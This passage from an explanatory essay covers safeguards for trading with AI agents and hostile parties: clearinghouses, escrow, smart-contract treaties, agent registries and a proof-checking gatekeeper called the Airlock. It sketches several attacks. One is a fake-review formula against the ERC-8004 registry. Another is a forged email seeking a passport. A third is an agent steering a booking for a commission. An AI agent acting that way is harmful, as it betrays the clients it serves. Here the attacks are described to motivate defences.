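*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting people who hire AI agents with safeguards similar to clearinghouses, builders' performance bonds and escrow. Clearinghouses let traders who barely know each other exchange large sums every day, and in escrow a third party holds a payment until the seller delivers. Under the proposed standard, an agent that needs to handle a client's money before anyone can check its work may first have to put up its own collateral.

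A clearinghouse combines deposits with an intermediary that takes over both sides of a deal. Suppose A agrees to sell B 100 tonnes of fuel in a month's time, at 10 a tonne:

1. **Novation.** The clearinghouse replaces the contract with two new ones. It buys the fuel from A and sells it to B, so each side now has a claim on the clearinghouse and none on the other.
2. **Initial margin.** Both sides leave a deposit. It should cover the likely change in price over the few days the clearinghouse would need to replace a member that failed, usually in at least 99 per cent of cases.
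3. **Variation margin.** If the price rises to 11 the next day, A's promise to sell at 10 costs it 100. A pays this to the clearinghouse, which passes it on to B. They repeat this every day, so no large debt builds up.
4. **Default.** If B misses a payment, the clearinghouse closes B's contract and looks for another buyer. It covers any loss from B's margin, then from B's share of a common default fund, then from some of its own capital, and finally from the other members' shares of the fund.
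5. **Settlement.** The fuel and the money change hands at the same moment, or neither does.

The last step guards against a danger that became famous in 1974, when German authorities closed the bank Herstatt after other banks had paid it marks that day. Those banks never received the dollars it owed them in return.

The deposits usually suffice. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the London clearinghouse LCH closed out interest-rate contracts with a face value of $9 trillion and needed only part of the margin Lehman had deposited. Deposits sometimes fall short, as in 2018, when a Norwegian electricity trader lost more than his margin at Nasdaq Clearing and the default fund had to pay €107 million.

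### A clearinghouse with two hostile members

A and B could copy the daily settlement by having their routers settle what they owe each other in slots, fuel and fines every evening. Neither could then gain more than a day's balance by walking away. Simultaneous exchange would also have prevented the dispute in which B used A's dawn slot and then delivered only 200 of 300 tonnes. B could first have put the fuel in a neutral depot, which would have released it to A when the slot passed to B.

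The default fund, however, works only with many members. If B defaults and A is the only other member, the fund contains only A's own money, and no one else can take over B's side of the deal. The clearinghouse can calculate a loss on fuel from the market price, but an hour's delay to a warship has no market price. The clearinghouse is also designed for members that can't pay, whereas B may be able to pay but refuse.

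A and B can't do without a third party by holding each other's deposits. Suppose each gives the other 12. If B cheats and A keeps B's 12 as a penalty, B can keep A's 12 in return, which cancels the penalty.

So the deposit has to be held somewhere else, and the host country can take it. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Much of it was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities and settles trades in them. Euroclear had no dispute with Russia over any trade, but it had to obey European sanctions.

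Sanctions like these can destroy the deposit's deterrent effect, because once a host has frozen B's deposit for unrelated reasons, B can no longer lose it by breaking the rule in the strait. The prospect of a freeze also weakens the deterrent. If B sees a one-in-four chance of losing the deposit whatever it does, the minimum deposit rises from 1.33 to 1.78.

A treaty can forbid the host country from seizing the money. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks, has had such protection since 1930. But in March 2022 it suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services, so protection from seizure didn't guarantee Russia the use of the bank. A and B could divide the deposits among three countries, so that one hostile government could block only a third of the money. All three would then have to carry out the arbitrators' rulings. The security account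 that paid American claims against Iran was in a Dutch bank, but it depended on a settlement both governments wanted to keep.

### Treaties that run on a blockchain

Some writers want to remove the host. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program on it that can hold and pay out digital money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes such a program as agreement, escrow agent and court system at once. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) questions how disputes over a treaty written as a smart contract could even begin, since the code carries out the treaty automatically.

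In *Smart treaties*, Lehmann (2025) tests the idea on two countries that want an automatic fine for aggression. He compares the program to a ticket machine, which can give back only money already inside it. The program can't withdraw money from either country's treasury, so both have to deposit the whole fine beforehand, which makes the treaty an escrow account with a new kind of bookkeeping.

The program can also use only the information on the blockchain. If A reports an attack and B denies it, somebody has to tell the program who is right. The political scientist Bernhard Reinsberg suggested in 2020 that a prediction market, where people bet on whether a breach took place, could do this. Lehmann objects that someone still has to establish the truth before the bets can pay out. A market that settles bets by its own final price is easy to manipulate, and B could afford to spend millions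 on bets to save a deposit of billions. Sensors could report breaches instead, but whoever controls them then becomes the arbitrator.

This objection is decisive for a charge of aggression, but less so for a late tanker. A and B could set up an account that pays out when any two of three parties sign: A, B and an arbitrator. If both coalitions' radars show the same breach, A and B can settle it without the arbitrator. If A and B disagree, the arbitrator decides by signing with one of them. The arbitrator can't take the money alone, but could by conspiring with one side.

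Lehmann is also sceptical about the money. He compares the sums a treaty would need with the $4.6 billion, in 2024 prices, that Libya deposited with a Swiss bank in 2003 over the bombing of Pan Am flight 103. Mining $4 billion in bitcoin would take about three and a half years, even with a tenth of the network's computing power. A country could buy the currency instead, but if its value then halved, the deposit might no longer deter anyone. Digital coins tied to the dollar would reduce this risk, but the companies that issue them can usually freeze them, so A and B would again depend on a host.

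Even without such a company, people can intervene. After a thief used a programming error to take $50 million from a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016, the community rewrote the record to undo the theft. When the United States imposed sanctions on the Ethereum service Tornado Cash in 2022, many operators who add transactions to the record left out those involving the service, which delayed the transactions but did not stop them.

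Lehmann concludes that the main advantage of smart treaties is that they put money outside any country's jurisdiction. This matters more than he suggests for two coalitions that fear sanctions. But each government still controls its own territory and ships. The program can fine B after a convoy has passed but can't stop the convoy, so B will send it if the passage is worth more to B than the deposit.

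### Spreading the mediator's power

A mediator that sees both sides' plans and moves their money is in a good position to cheat them. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers who study cooperation between AI systems too often assume the mediator is honest. They recommend devices that spread this power among many computers and use cryptography to check the results. Such devices already operate on blockchains, where people and trading programs attack them for up to billions of dollars, an incentive to cheat that no laboratory experiment matches.

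These attacks also show that decentralisation doesn't remove the mediator. On a blockchain, whoever orders the next group of transactions can see them before they take effect. Suppose A and B bid for a spare slot in an auction run by a smart contract, and A offers 50. Whoever orders the transactions could tell B, which could then offer 51. A and B can prevent this by first publishing only hashes of their bids and revealing the bids once both hashes are on record.

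False information is harder to deal with. A device can apply its rules perfectly to a ship position that B invented. Many devices accept a claim unless somebody challenges it, and then punish those who lied. Sun and colleagues warn that this fails when a single lie can bring an enormous gain, and cite a loss of $20 million. Cryptographic proof that a calculation is correct removes the need to wait for a challenge, but it doesn't show whether the data were true. In 2023, it also made a model the size of GPT-2 take 10 to 20 times as long to run.

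Later systems for trade between AI agents have the same gap. In *SoK*, a survey of this infrastructure, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out that an escrow program can work exactly as designed and still pay for bad work, because it releases the money when an authorised evaluator approves. Of the 12 systems and standards they examined, seven limited the risk of approving work that didn't meet the agreed terms, but only partly or under extra assumptions. The other five didn't limit it at all.

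Public registries of agents are even less reliable. ERC-8004, the registry standard with the cheap fake reviews, had attracted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3, 4 and 15 per cent of the agents on the respective blockchains had a valid file and listed a service they offered. One fake review can also overwhelm all the honest ones, because the standard averages scores and hardly limits their size. To move the average of n reviews from m to a target τ, an attacker has to submit a score of

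(n + 1)τ − nm.

The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, with an average score of 99.9. One more review with a score of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

A and B don't need strangers' opinions of each other. The standard's registry of independent checks on an agent's work would be more useful to them, and deposits or attestation could back those checks. Nobody had yet put the registry into operation on the three blockchains when Xiong and colleagues finished collecting their data.

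### Blocking a breach before it happens

A deposit can deter a breach or compensate for it, but some breaches are too harmful to rely on either. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a gatekeeper, the Airlock, that prevents an agent from breaking a contract. Both sides write their terms in a formal language, and the agent can act only through the Airlock. For each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the terms will still hold, whatever happens next within an agreed model of the world. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

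In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels with a rating of at least 7, and allows the agent to send a passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. If the agent tries to book a bad hotel that pays it a commission, the booking fails because the agent can't prove that the hotel meets the terms. A forged email that asks for the passport fails in the same way. When the agent proves that it has booked every night and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the fee, and the family can't withhold it.

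Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold even if the agent is malicious. A could therefore use an Airlock to pay B for fuel without trusting B's router or knowing how it works. B's router could also use one to stay within its mandate, for example by never promising more than 500 tonnes across all its deals.

The guarantee depends on conditions outside the Airlock. A and B would use attestation to confirm that it runs the agreed software, but relying on attestation is risky if either side has physical access to the machine. If a depot wrongly reports that it has received the fuel, the agent can use that report as proof of delivery and collect the money. The Airlock also controls only what the two sides have put in its custody. It can withhold a payment or a password, but it can't physically close the strait. It could control the valve on a pipeline, although B could send someone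 to open the valve by hand.
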